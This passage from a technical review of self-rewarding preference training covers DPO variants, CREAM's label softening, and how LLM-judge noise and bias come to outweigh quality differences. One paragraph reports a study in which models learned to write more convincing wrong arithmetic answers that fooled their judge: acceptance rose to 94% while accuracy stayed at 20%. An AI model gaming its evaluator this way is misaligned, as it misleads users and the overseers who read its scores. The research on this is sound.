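| DivPO, $\rho=0.3$ | 41.70 | 41.41 | 1,327 | 1,985 |
| DivPO, $\rho=0.4$ | 42.29 | 42.50 | 1,455 | 2,138 |
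| DivPO, $\rho=0.5$ | 31.31 | 32.82 | 1,910 | 3,878 |

With $\rho=0.4$, the answers have 46% more distinct words than under ordinary DPO. Longer answers contain more distinct words, but length can't explain the whole effect, since the answers for $\rho=0.2$ are shorter than ordinary DPO's and still have 18% more. The ordinary win rates have standard errors of about 1.4 points, so the gains in quality could be due to chance. Quality shows no sign of a loss until $\rho=0.5$, when the length-controlled win rate drops 10 points below ordinary DPO's.

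In another test, the model wrote five keywords for a story. With $\rho=0.3$, DivPO's keywords were 74.6% more diverse than ordinary DPO's, but their quality, measured by reward score, was 6.4% lower.

In the experiment closest to a self-rewarding loop, the model was asked for a random character with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. It either wrote all its training answers in advance or kept writing new ones as it trained, in which case any loss of variety carried over into the later pairs. Before training, 24.1% of the names, cities and occupations were distinct. Ordinary DPO lowered this to 20.4% with answers written in advance and to 8.5% with new ones, while DivPO with new answers raised it to 54.1%. But the reward depended only on whether the output had the right format, so the model could vary the details without losing any reward.

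DivPO would be easy to add to self-rewarding training because the model can supply the probabilities itself. A five-point judge often gives several answers the same top grade, and DivPO would then choose the rarest of them. It is less clear whether this would keep the preference signal strong. Lanchantin and colleagues used only one model, and they measured how much the answers differed in wording, but later rounds also need answers that differ in quality.

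### Averaging earlier models into the reference

Fu and Xue leave the pairs as they are and change the reference model. In their iterative DPO baseline, which declined after round two, the latest model becomes the reference for the next round. Anything it has learned from wrong labels is then part of the standard against which DPO measures further change. Their method, TPMM-DPO, instead builds the reference by averaging the parameters $\theta^{(t)}$ of all the models so far:

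$$
\theta^*=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\alpha_t\,\theta^{(t)},\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{e^{w_t}}{\sum_k e^{w_k}}.
$$

The second formula turns any set of numbers $w_t$ into positive weights that add up to one. The models themselves stay frozen while training adjusts the $w_t$ to minimize

$$
-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\pi_{\theta^*}(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\theta^*}(y_l\mid x)]\big)\Big]-\lambda H(\alpha),\qquad H(\alpha)=-\sum_t\alpha_t\log\alpha_t.
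$$

The first term, an average over preference pairs, favors weights that make the averaged model give the chosen answers more probability than the rejected ones. The second favors even weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. With $\lambda=0$, the weight tended to concentrate on a single model, and the final win rate against the fine-tuned starting model was 63.0%. The win rate was 68.4% with $\lambda=0.1$ and 64.8% with $\lambda=0.5$, which made the weights nearly equal.

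In runs where 10% of the pairs had swapped labels, TPMM-DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 38.8% against GPT-4.1-nano after round three, compared with 31.6% for a plain average of the models and 23.4% for ordinary iterative DPO. Win rates against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano, were closer together, at 68.4%, 63.7% and 59.7% respectively.

Fu and Xue attribute the improvement to less buildup of label errors. This can't be the whole explanation, because the method also helped when they swapped no labels, raising the third-round win rate from 63.9% to 70.8%. Part of the benefit may come from staying closer to the earlier models. When the reference resets every round, DPO discourages large changes only within that round, but an average that includes earlier models also discourages drift over the whole run. The gains without swapped labels still shrank, from 8.2 points to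 7.9 and then 4.7.

TPMM-DPO mainly limits the damage from training on poor pairs. It doesn't make the two answers in a pair more different. In a self-rewarding loop, the model's own labels would also determine the weights given to earlier models, so they could favor whichever model best fits the judge's mistakes. A plain average avoids this risk and still beat ordinary iterative DPO by 8.2 points of length-controlled win rate.

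### Controlling the DPO weight

*LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) addresses the fall in the weight DPO gives a pair once the model separates its two answers by a wide margin. Near-identical answers tend to keep the margin small, so the method has little to correct in such pairs.

Let $m$ be the margin before multiplication by $\beta$, averaged over a batch of pairs. The method tracks $\sigma(-\beta m)$, the weight of a pair with this average margin. Once the weight falls below a threshold, the method adjusts $\beta$ after every batch:

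$$
\beta_{k+1}=\beta_k\exp\!\big[-\eta\,(\beta_k m_k-z^*)\big].
$$

Here $k$ counts the batches, $z^*$ is the target for $\beta m$, and $\eta$ controls how quickly $\beta$ adjusts. For example, with $\beta=0.01$ and $m=60$, $\beta m$ is 0.6 and the weight is 0.35. If the target is 0.4, the rule gradually lowers $\beta$ to about 0.0067, which raises the weight to 0.40.

This doesn't make the gradient larger, because $\beta$ also multiplies the whole gradient. In the example, $\beta$ times the weight falls by about 25%. Qu and colleagues measured an average gradient size of 73.4 with their method, compared with 90.3 with ordinary DPO. The benefit may instead come from weighting the pairs more evenly. For two pairs with margins of 20 and 100, lowering $\beta$ this way changes the weights from 0.45 and 0.27 to 0.47 and 0.34, so the pair with the wider margin counts for relatively more.

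After one pass over UltraFeedback, LSC-DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 22.7% with Llama 3 8B, compared with 19.2% for ordinary DPO. With Qwen3 8B, the rates were 22.1% and 17.2%. The standard errors are typically 1.0 to 1.2 points, so the gains are probably real. Changing $\beta$ on a fixed schedule between the same starting and final values gave Llama at most 20.3%, which suggests that adjusting $\beta$ in response to the margin helps.

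But the result depends heavily on the target. Llama did best with $z^*=0.40$ and Qwen with 0.35. Qwen scored only 18.9% at 0.40. At 0.20, which keeps the weight even higher, Llama scored 4.3%, below the 6.8% it had before preference training. The main results use the best of eight targets for each model, so they may be somewhat optimistic, although Qu and colleagues had first narrowed the range on a different dataset.

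They also found a reason to be cautious about AlpacaEval gains in general. They used Arena-Hard to retest published Llama 3 8B models from an earlier study, with GPT-4.1 as the grader because the original grader was no longer available. The fine-tuned model scored 26.4%, and all eight models with further preference training scored lower, including the DPO model at 16.3%. They did not include LSC-DPO in this test.

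Self-rewarding training resets the reference each round, which restores the weight. LSC-DPO could still help within a round if the margin grows quickly, as it might in Temporal Self-Rewarding when the old rejected answers are easy to reject. Qu and colleagues did not test this combination.

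## How judge errors come to outweigh quality differences

Self-rewarding training depends on the model's own scores, which contain errors. As the answers to a prompt become closer in quality, errors of the same size determine more of the ranking, so the labels can get worse even if the judge does not. Judge errors probably explain much of the decline in weak models, but they explain less of the plateau, because runs with outside judges level off too.

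### The same judge, more wrong labels

Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus a random error. Among the answers to one prompt, quality has a standard deviation of $s$, as before, and the error has a standard deviation of $t$. If both follow normal distributions, the expected true gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored of $K$ answers is

$$
d_K\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+t^2}},\qquad d_7\approx 2.70.
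$$

This is the earlier formula $\rho\,d_K\,s$ with the correlation between score and quality written as $\rho=s/\sqrt{s^2+t^2}$. The correlation therefore falls when the spread in quality, $s$, falls. The table shows the effect for seven answers and a constant error of $t=0.5$.

| Spread in quality, $s$ | Expected gap in scores | Expected gap in true quality | Pairs with the worse answer chosen |
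|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.02 | 2.42 | under 1% |
| 1/2 | 1.91 | 0.96 | about 5% |
| 1/3 | 1.63 | 0.50 | about 12% |

A threefold fall in spread makes the true gap almost five times smaller here, compared with three times smaller under a perfect judge. If $t$ is much larger than $s$, the formula is close to $d_K s^2/t$, and the same fall makes the gap up to nine times smaller. Temporal Self-Rewarding measured a drop of that size. The calculation is only an illustration, though, because the paper did not measure $s$ or $t$, and other combinations of the two would fit equally well.

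The gap in scores shrinks much less than the gap in quality, so anyone who monitors only the loop's own scores will underestimate how much the quality gap has shrunk.

A judge's reliability thus depends partly on the answers it grades. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) defines reliability as the share of score variation that reflects true quality, and treats values above 0.7 as acceptable. In the notation here, that share is $s^2/(s^2+t^2)$. The judge in the table has a reliability of 0.80 when $s=1$ and 0.31 when $s=1/3$. A good result on a benchmark of very different answers is therefore weak evidence that a judge can rank seven answers from one model.

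Grading each answer several times reduces the part of the error that changes between gradings. If all of the error changes, three grades per answer, as in the original self-rewarding experiments, raise the true gap at $s=1/3$ from 0.50 to 0.68. Eleven grades, as in *Meta-Rewarding*, raise it to 0.82, and a perfect judge would raise it to 0.90.

When answers are simply right or wrong, noisy verdicts can also support a good deal of learning early on and much less later. In *RLSR* (2025), Qwen 2.5 7B learned to solve simple integrals by reinforcement learning on its own verdicts. It wrongly accepted about 10% of incorrect solutions and wrongly rejected about 10% of correct ones, yet it kept improving on both training and test problems. It started at 54% accuracy, after allowing for formatting mistakes. At that level, about 88% of the solutions that such a judge rejects are wrong. If the model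 reached 90% accuracy and the judge's error rates stayed the same, only half of the rejected solutions would be wrong.

### How noisy the judges are

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) provides direct evidence that close pairs are harder to judge. Its experiments use Gemma-4 4B as the judge in self-rewarding training on moral arguments. The judge compares each pair of arguments twice, with the order reversed the second time. Its verdict changed with the order in 35.1% of pairs where people had almost no preference, and in 22.7% of pairs where people's preference was strongest. For a 31B judge, the figures were 16.6% and 2.6%. These reversals partly reflect a bias toward the first or second position, but such a bias changes the verdict mainly when there is little other difference between the arguments.

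Training did not make the 4B judge noticeably less accurate. On 6,433 pairs where it gave a stable verdict both before and after training, it agreed with people roughly 82% of the time at both points. The assumption of a constant judge is therefore reasonable, at least in that experiment.

Judges also give different verdicts on the same input. *Rating Roulette* (2025) measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Over three runs on MT-Bench, alpha was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 and 0.563 for Qwen 3, well below the usual standard of 0.8. Qwen 3 gave the same judgment all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Its alpha was close to 0.8 on SummaC, which tests whether summaries are faithful to their sources. In *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of computer-use agents, repeating a judgment changed only 6% to 9% of verdicts. The amount of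 noise depends on the task, and open-ended chat seems to be one of the harder cases.

Some of this noise is easy to avoid. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had eleven models score essays repeatedly and found that random sampling of the judge's words caused 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated scores. Setting the sampling temperature to zero would remove that part, but a judge can still give the same wrong score every time.

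### Noise and bias do different damage

All pairs start a round with the same DPO weight, so a reversed label pushes the model in the wrong direction as hard as a correct label would push it in the right one. If a random share $p$ of the labels is wrong, the average gradient is $1-2p$ times what it would be with correct labels, and its direction stays the same. With 12% of labels reversed, 76% of the average gradient remains. Real judge errors should do less harm than random ones, because judges mostly mislabel pairs whose answers are about equally good.

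*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found a similar pattern in reward models trained on human preferences with randomly swapped labels. As the share of swapped labels grew, the difference in reward between preferred and rejected answers shrank steadily. But the smaller of the two models tested still ranked more than 61% of pairs correctly with 30% of the labels swapped, and its accuracy fell to chance only when 50% were swapped.

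Bias, by contrast, pushes training consistently in the wrong direction. Suppose the judge in the earlier example also adds 0.3 points for each standard deviation of extra length, and length is unrelated to quality. With $s=1$, the chosen answer is on average 2.34 points better than the rejected one and 0.70 standard deviations longer. With $s=1/3$, it is only 0.45 points better but 1.21 standard deviations longer. The judge's length bias is the same in both cases, but it affects the choice more when the answers differ less in quality.

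Averaging more grades would increase both the useful difference in quality and the spurious difference in length. If averaging removed all the random error at $s=1/3$, the chosen answer would be 0.67 points better and 1.81 standard deviations longer. *LLM Judges as Raters* reaches much the same conclusion about essays: "replication sharpens a biased estimate." One bias that the essay study measured, general severity, would do little harm in self-rewarding training, because a judge that takes a point off every answer still ranks the answers to a prompt in the same order.

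Bias can also raise the scores while quality stays the same. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on arithmetic problems from GSM8K, with step-by-step reasoning suppressed and a judge that could not see the correct answers. The models learned to write more convincing wrong answers. During training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at 20%.

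Adding more judges did not solve the problem. Judges from three model families still accepted 55% of these wrong answers when all of them had to approve. *OSReward* also found that judges' mistakes overlapped, and a majority vote among its three best judges was only about a point more accurate than the best judge alone. Averaging helps when judges' errors are independent, but different language models seem to share many of theirs.

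Noise can turn into bias if a judge learns from noisy labels. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, took pairs labelled by a "golden" reward model, swapped some of the labels, and trained a preference model on the result. They used this preference model to choose pairs for three rounds of iterative DPO with Pythia 2.8B, and used the golden model to measure how much the answers improved over those of the fine-tuned starting model.

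| Share of labels swapped | Reward gain after round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 | 1.20 | 1.71 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| 45% | −1.21 | −1.51 | −1.50 |

The model still improved every round when 30% of the judge's training labels were swapped, but with 45% swapped, it became much worse than the starting model in a single round. Random labels alone should have left it roughly where it began, as happened when Fu and Xue swapped half the labels. Their swaps, however, came after the judge had scored the answers, whereas here the judge learned from the swapped labels. It may have picked up an accidental pattern and applied it to every prompt. In *Aligning to Illusions*, for example, a reward model trained on pure noise ranked answers by length.

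A self-rewarding model runs the same risk, since each round trains the next round's judge on labels that may be wrong.

### How much successive models disagree

In the CREAM paper, Wang and colleagues attribute the diminishing gains to an accumulating "rewarding bias". Their main example is a judge that has to choose between two equally good answers. This arbitrary choice is noise in the sense used here, and it becomes bias only if later rounds learn and repeat it.

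A test for this problem had successive versions of Llama 3 rank the same five answers to each prompt. Kendall's tau is the share of answer pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. When there are no ties, the consistency rate is the share of pairs put in the same order.

| Ordinary self-rewarding, Llama 3 | Kendall's tau | Consistency rate | Same best and same worst answer |
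|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison | −0.22 | 39% | 3% of prompts |
| Second comparison | −0.08 | 46% | 12% of prompts |
| Two random rankings | 0 | 50% | 5% of prompts |

The second pair of models agreed on the best and worst answers more often than chance, but for 88% of prompts they would have produced different preference pairs. The standard deviation of tau across prompts was 0.41 in the first comparison and 0.38 in the second, about the same as the 0.41 expected for random orderings of five answers. The Spearman correlations in the same table are 0.36 and 0.50, but they appear to be on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.50 means no correlation.

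These rankings use implicit rewards, and a given model always assigns the same implicit reward to the same answer. The disagreement therefore comes from training rather than from sampling a judge's written grades, and we can infer little from it about how consistent a prompted judge would be.

The first comparison is also hard to interpret because the two judges are scored differently. When one judge is the initial model, which is CREAM's reference, its implicit reward is zero for every answer, so CREAM ranks answers by that model's log-probability instead. The other judge's score is its own log-probability minus the initial model's. An answer to which the initial model assigns a low probability therefore ranks low in one list and tends to rank higher in the other, which pushes tau below zero even if neither judge is especially bad.

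The paper's labels leave some doubt about whether the rule applies to the −0.22. The comparison is labeled M2 against M1, which would not need the rule. But another table gives the same consistency rate, 0.39, for the first round's training data, where the algorithm compares M1 with the initial model and does need the rule. The second comparison is safer evidence, and its agreement is still slightly below chance.

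Random errors do not easily explain agreement as low as 46%. Wang and colleagues report that their models ranked at most about 70% of pairs correctly, both on RewardBench and on self-written answers with known correct rankings. Two judges with 70% accuracy and independent errors would agree on 58% of pairs. The observed 46% suggests that the models were much less accurate on the answers in this comparison, or that training changed which features they rewarded. High agreement would not prove accuracy, because two models with the same bias can agree perfectly.

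### Why implicit rewards may be poor judges

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares implicit rewards with explicit ones, which come from a small extra layer that turns the model's internal representation of an answer into a score. Both can use the same language model, training data and loss, but implicit rewards usually generalize worse, especially to unfamiliar data. The main reason, according to the paper's theory and experiments, is that implicit rewards depend more on superficial features of individual tokens. A paraphrase can therefore earn a different reward even though its quality is the same.

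Zhang and colleagues tested the same difference on the task that matters most for self-rewarding training, which is picking out the best and worst of several answers. They trained both kinds of preference model from the same fine-tuned Pythia checkpoint, with the same data and optimizer settings, then sampled between 2 and 16 answers to each test prompt. The explicit model was more accurate at every sample size.

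Zhang and colleagues also trained both versions on randomly flipped labels. The implicit version memorized the labels completely, while the explicit one stayed at chance. They link this to the number of parameters each can fit to preferences. The explicit score adds one weight per dimension of the internal representation, whereas the implicit reward uses the whole output layer, which has a separate set of weights for every token in the vocabulary. A model that scores answers by implicit reward could therefore memorize one round's wrong labels and carry them into the next round's scores.

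This evidence mainly concerns methods such as DICE and CREAM, and does not show that a prompted judge would do better. In the CREAM experiments, a prompted judge did worse than implicit rewards, with an average accuracy of 77.62 after round one and 77.17 after round two, compared with 80.99 and 80.71. Small models may be poor judges with either method.

### What changes with an outside judge

In the runs described earlier, improvement still slowed with outside scores, but comparing these with self-scoring shows how much damage the model's own errors do. The table gives the CREAM paper's average accuracies on five tests. The outside scores came from the reward model InternLM2 and the correct answers to the test-style questions.

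| Model | Source of scores | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Own | 49.35 | 48.00 | 40.08 |
| | Outside | 49.35 | 58.86 | 59.35 |
| Llama 3 | Own | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 |
| | Outside | 80.24 | 83.09 | 82.12 |

After two rounds, Llama 2 ended up 19 points higher when an outside judge scored its responses than when it scored them itself. The better labels turned a decline into a large gain, so judge errors almost certainly caused most of the decline. The larger Llama 2 13B also got worse when it scored itself, falling from 55.41 to 54.88 and then 49.33, though that experiment had no outside judge for comparison.

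Even with the outside scores, Llama 2 leveled off, gaining 9.5 points in the first round but only 0.5 in the second. Llama 3's score on GSM8K dropped, and its average on the other four tests stayed at about 83.6.

The correct answers give the model information that it may not have had, so part of the improvement could come from that information rather than from removing the judge's mistakes.

The Auto-J runs in the Temporal Self-Rewarding paper are a cleaner comparison on chat tests. Wang and colleagues used 6B and 13B versions of the judge. Neither changed between rounds, so the grading also couldn't drift.

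| Judge | Length-controlled win rate by round | Ordinary win rate, round 4 | Arena-Hard, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 13.29, 17.00, 17.54, 19.92 | 19.69 | 8.8 |
| Auto-J 6B | 16.28, 18.15, 19.64, 20.95 | 22.36 | 10.0 |
| Auto-J 13B | 14.59, 19.42, 21.43, 19.59 | 28.94 | 13.8 |

The 13B judge has a large lead over self-scoring in ordinary win rate, but after correction for length, all three runs end within 1.4 points of each other, about the standard error of a single score. The 13B run also has a clear lead on Arena-Hard, so length may not explain its whole advantage. But in the last round its length-controlled win rate fell while its ordinary win rate rose, as one would expect if the judge favored longer answers. An outside judge can have its own bias, which keeping it fixed does not remove.

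The gains also shrank with Auto-J 6B. Its length-controlled win rate rose by 7.6 points in round one, then by 1.9, 1.5 and 1.3.

Judge error could still explain a slowdown under outside judges. Auto-J also makes mistakes, and by the formula above, its labels should get less accurate as the answers become more alike. Testing this directly would require nearly error-free scores for open-ended chat, which no one has. The closest substitute is the CREAM run with correct answers, which levelled off after one round.

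Judge errors therefore explain most of Llama 2's decline and part of the 1.4-point difference in how high Llama 3 climbed after two rounds. They explain the shrinking gains after round one less well, since gains shrank with every judge tested. The steepest fall was Llama 3's loss of 12 points from round two to round five. Wang and colleagues tested an outside judge for only two rounds, so the evidence that judge errors caused this fall is indirect. CREAM's remedy, in which the model still scores itself but training relies less on its labels, avoided most of the fall.

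## Softening labels when successive judges disagree

Training can rely less on a model's labels when they are little better than guesses. Wang and colleagues' *CREAM* has two successive versions of the model rank the same answers, and it weakens the labels when the rankings differ. With Llama 3, this avoided the steep fall in accuracy seen in ordinary self-rewarding training, although accuracy still levelled off after the third round. It is less clear that disagreement identifies incorrect labels, because simpler ways of restraining training gave a weaker model much of the same protection. Zhou and colleagues instead compare two judges inside one model and train them to agree.

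### From five answers to a consistency rate

Disagreement between two judges can be a sign that neither has a good reason for its choice. Self-rewarding training has no outside judge to consult, so CREAM uses the model from one round earlier. Each round has these steps:

1. The current model writes five answers to every prompt.
2. The current model's implicit reward, measured against the initial model, ranks them.
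3. The previous model ranks the same five answers in the same way, except in the first round, when it is the initial model and ranks them by plain log-probability.
4. For each prompt, Kendall's tau compares the two rankings.
5. The average of $(\tau+1)/2$ over all prompts is the consistency rate $C$.
6. The current model's top answer becomes the chosen one and its bottom answer the rejected one.
7. Training minimizes $C$ times the DPO loss on these pairs plus $1-C$ times the DPO loss on the same pairs with the labels reversed.

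Suppose the current model ranks five answers in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the previous model ranks them in the order 2, 1, 5, 3, 4. Five answers form ten pairs, and the models disagree on three of them: 1 and 2, 3 and 5, and 4 and 5. Tau is then $(7-3)/10=0.4$, which gives a consistency rate of 0.7. If 0.7 is also the average over all prompts, the current model's labels get 70% of the weight and the reversed labels get 30%.

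### How the softened loss changes training

Let $m$ be the margin between the two answers' implicit rewards. The DPO loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and reversing the labels changes the sign of $m$, so the softened loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_C=-C\log\sigma(m)-(1-C)\log\sigma(-m).
$$

The derivative of $\log\sigma(m)$ is $1-\sigma(m)$, and that of $\log\sigma(-m)$ is $-\sigma(m)$. Therefore

$$
\frac{d\mathcal{L}_C}{dm}=-C\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)+(1-C)\,\sigma(m)=\sigma(m)-C.
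$$

Here $\sigma(m)$ is the model's predicted preference, the probability it gives to the chosen answer being better. Training raises the margin in proportion to $C-\sigma(m)$ and stops when the prediction equals $C$, at

$$
m^*=\log\frac{C}{1-C}.
$$

For $C=0.7$ the target margin is 0.85. In the tablecloth example, training had brought the margin to 0.7 and the predicted preference to 0.67. Ordinary DPO would still raise the margin with a weight of 0.33, but with the softened loss the weight is 0.03. If the margin went past 0.85, the softened loss would bring it back down.

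This is label smoothing, a common classification technique that replaces a target probability of 1 with a lower one. Multiplying the ordinary DPO loss by $C$ would have a different effect. The weight would be $C\,(1-\sigma(m))$, which is always positive, so training would keep pushing the margin wider with no finite target.

### Results over five rounds

The table shows Llama 3's average accuracy on the five tests, with the consistency rate that the paper lists for each round's training data.

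| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
| CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 | 83.65 | 83.08 | 82.73 |
| CREAM, GSM8K only | 78.39 | 81.04 | 81.73 | 82.26 | 81.73 | 82.49 |
| CREAM's consistency rate | – | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

After five rounds, CREAM is 14 points ahead of the ordinary run, mainly because the ordinary run collapsed. CREAM gained 1.5, 1.7 and 0.3 points in the first three rounds, then lost 0.6 and 0.3. If the tests have their usual sizes, the average has a standard error of about half a point, so the late losses could be due to chance. With CREAM, the model's scores levelled off instead of falling steeply.

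Llama 2 benefited less. Its accuracy was 49.25 before any fine-tuning, 49.35 after it, and then 48.83 and 50.51 after the first and second rounds of CREAM. Ordinary self-rewarding training lowered accuracy to 40.08, while training with outside scores raised it to 59.35. Softening the labels therefore closed about half of the gap between self-scoring and outside scoring, nearly all of it by preventing the drop in accuracy.

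The larger Llama 2 13B improved steadily with CREAM, from 55.41 to 56.11 and then 57.46, while ordinary training made it worse. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3 8B without chat training. It scored 34.52 after fine-tuning and 42.67 after two rounds of CREAM, compared with 35.55 for ordinary training. But the final model solved 56% of the GSM8K problems and only 39% of the easy science questions. It probably had trouble answering multiple-choice questions in the right format, and part of the gain may come from learning to do so.

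Softening also helped when a prompted judge supplied the scores. After two rounds, Llama 3 reached 80.59 with softened labels and 77.17 without them. The fine-tuned model began at 80.24, so softening again mostly prevented a loss.

### Comparison with simpler restraints

Training less hard on doubtful labels could help even if nobody knew which labels were doubtful. Wang and colleagues compared CREAM with several methods that restrain training in other ways:

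- **Fixed rate.** The loss is the same as in CREAM, but $C$ is a constant that the researchers picked from several values.
- **KL penalty.** The loss has an extra term for the squared difference between the two answers' probability ratios.
- **Ensemble mean.** Three models trained at different learning rates score each answer, and their average reward determines the ranking.
- **Down-weighted DPO.** The ordinary loss is multiplied by 0.25.

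| Method | Llama 3, round 1 | Llama 3, round 2 | Llama 2, round 1 | Llama 2, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 80.99 | 80.71 | 48.00 | 40.08 |
| Fixed rate | 80.89 | 81.29 | 48.22 | 49.95 |
| KL penalty | 81.03 | 81.81 | 48.40 | 48.08 |
| Ensemble mean | 81.49 | 81.34 | – | – |
| Down-weighted DPO | 81.29 | 81.32 | – | – |
| CREAM | 81.72 | 83.37 | 48.83 | 50.51 |

On Llama 3, CREAM scores 1.6 points above the best alternative, and the alternatives are within 0.6 points of one another. The paper reports only one score per setting, so it is unclear whether CREAM's advantage would hold if the training were repeated. On Llama 2, smoothing labels at a fixed rate scores 9.9 points above the ordinary method and CREAM scores 10.4 points above it, so almost all of the gain there came from smoothing the labels at all rather than from measuring how much to smooth them.

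The outside-judge run with Llama 3 supports the same conclusion. The outside judge's labels were based partly on correct answers, so CREAM's can hardly have been more accurate, yet CREAM scored 83.37 after round two and the outside-judge run scored 82.12. Most of the difference is on GSM8K, where CREAM scored 81.73 and the outside-judge run scored 76.04. Ordinary DPO may change the model too much at these settings, even with good labels. A run that softened the outside judge's labels would test this, but Wang and colleagues did not include one.

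The reference model may matter too. The paper uses the same symbol for the reference model in the scores and in the loss, and defines it as the initial model. If the loss does use the initial model, each pair's margin includes all the change since before fine-tuning, and the target margin limits drift over the whole run. Ordinary DPO has no such limit, which could explain why its damage kept growing. None of the simpler methods ran for more than two rounds, so it is unknown whether they would also have prevented the collapse in rounds four and five.

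### One rate for every pair

Wang and colleagues want the model to learn less from doubtful pairs than from clear ones, but their algorithm softens every label using the same averaged rate, whether the two models agree completely on the pair or disagree completely.

They also tested a version that uses each prompt's own rate, which best matches the motivation for the method. It scored 81.16 and 82.24 over two rounds, compared with 81.72 and 83.37 for the averaged version. They attribute the gap to the lower variance of an average, which is plausible because ten pairs of answers give only a rough estimate for a single prompt.

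Another experiment softened the labels only for prompts whose own agreement rate was below a threshold and used ordinary DPO for the rest. After two rounds, a threshold of 0.1 gave 81.34, thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 gave about 82.3, and 0.9 gave 83.38, the same as softening the labels for every prompt. Scores rose as softening spread to prompts on which the models largely agreed, which suggests that the benefit did not come mainly from catching doubtful cases.

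Measuring agreement with a much better outside judge, instead of with the previous model, made little difference. Llama 3's first-round average was 81.58 with the outside judge and 81.72 with the previous model. Llama 2's was 50.16 and 48.83, respectively. The current model still produced the labels, so the outside judge affected training only through one number, the measured agreement.

The choice of agreement measure affected the scores about as much. Llama 3 averaged 82.14 after round two with Spearman's correlation in place of Kendall's tau, and 81.41 with a measure that checks only whether the models agree on both the best and the worst answer.

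### A first-round rate below one half

At the first-round consistency rate of 0.39, the gradient above gives a target margin of $\log(0.39/0.61)\approx-0.45$. Training from a margin of zero would lower the chosen answer's reward relative to the rejected one's, so the model would learn to prefer the answer it had ranked last.

Wang and colleagues reply that a rate of 0.39 is acceptable and "will not result in heavily relying on reverse preferences". They add that a rate near zero should hardly ever occur, because two successive models would have to rank answers in exactly opposite orders. But labels reverse at any rate below one half. In the same appendix, they give the gradient formula and note that a rate of $C=1/2$ makes the model indifferent between the answers.

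The reversed push is weak. At a margin of zero its strength is 0.11, compared with 0.5 for ordinary DPO, and it fades as the margin approaches −0.45. Limiting the push in this way seems to matter a great deal. Multiplying the ordinary loss by −0.25 gave an initial push about as strong, at 0.125, but it grew as the margin fell, and the model lost the ability to write fluent sentences.

Even so, CREAM's first round raised Llama 3's accuracy by 1.5 points, possibly because the run did not use a rate of 0.39. Another table lists 0.73 for CREAM's first comparison of successive models. Both tables list 0.92 for the next comparison, so a shift in numbering cannot explain the difference.

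The direction of the labels may also have mattered little in that round, because the scores were only an indirect measure of quality. The special rule for the initial model, which Wang and colleagues also use in their published code, could have produced a low rate by itself.

The theory behind CREAM does not allow a rate below one half either. It starts from the DPO loss and adds $\lambda$ times a penalty, $-\log\sigma(m)-\log\sigma(-m)$, that is smallest when the model is indifferent between the two answers. Dividing the sum by $1+2\lambda$ gives the softened loss with

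$$
C=\frac{1+\lambda}{1+2\lambda},
$$

which lies between 1/2 and 1 for any $\lambda\ge 0$. The theorem defines $C$ this way, but the proof uses the same letter for $\lambda/(1+2\lambda)$. The two quantities add up to 1, and the proof also swaps their places in the loss, so the mismatch is only one of notation.

The algorithm uses $1-C$ as the measure of disagreement $\lambda$, an approximation that is accurate only when $\lambda$ is small. At $\lambda=0.61$, it gives $C=0.39$, which reverses the labels, whereas the exact formula gives $C\approx0.725$ and would have kept their direction. Another simple correction would be to keep $C$ from falling below one half.

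### High agreement can coexist with low accuracy

Successive versions of one model are likely to share mistakes, because the newer version starts from the older one's parameters and trains on labels the older one produced.

A rough calculation suggests that agreement between successive judges is weak evidence that a label is correct. CREAM's successive models agreed on 92% of pairs in the second round, while the models in the paper ranked at most about 70% of pairs correctly. Suppose two judges are each right on 70% of pairs and disagree on 8%. Exactly one is wrong whenever they disagree, so each is wrong alone on about 4% of pairs. Each is wrong on 30% overall, so both are wrong on about 26%. Agreement then raises the chance that a label is correct from 70% to only about 72%, compared with 84% if their errors were independent. The 92% and 70% figures come from different sets of answers,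 so the calculation is only indicative.

A high rate can also mean that the model has stopped changing. If a round of training left the model unchanged, the next comparison would give a rate of 1. Softened labels change the model less, which by itself should bring successive rankings closer together. The higher rate then makes the next round's labels firmer. The jump from 0.39 to 0.92 after one round is as consistent with this explanation as with better judgment.

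Some evidence suggests that CREAM improves a model's judgment. Its models ranked answers more accurately than those from ordinary self-rewarding training, both on RewardBench and on self-written answers with known rankings. But ordinary training was damaging its model, so CREAM may only have preserved an ability that the other model lost.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove guarantees for a simplified loop that illustrates the difference between agreement and accuracy. Each answer's reward is its log-probability under the current model. If $1/b$ is the strength of the penalty for leaving that model, the ideal update is

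$$
\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\,b\log\pi_t(y\mid x)}=\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+b}.
$$

With $b=1$, a model that gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 moves to 0.69 and 0.31. The more probable answer gains in every round, whether or not it is correct, so two successive models would rank answers by probability in the same order.

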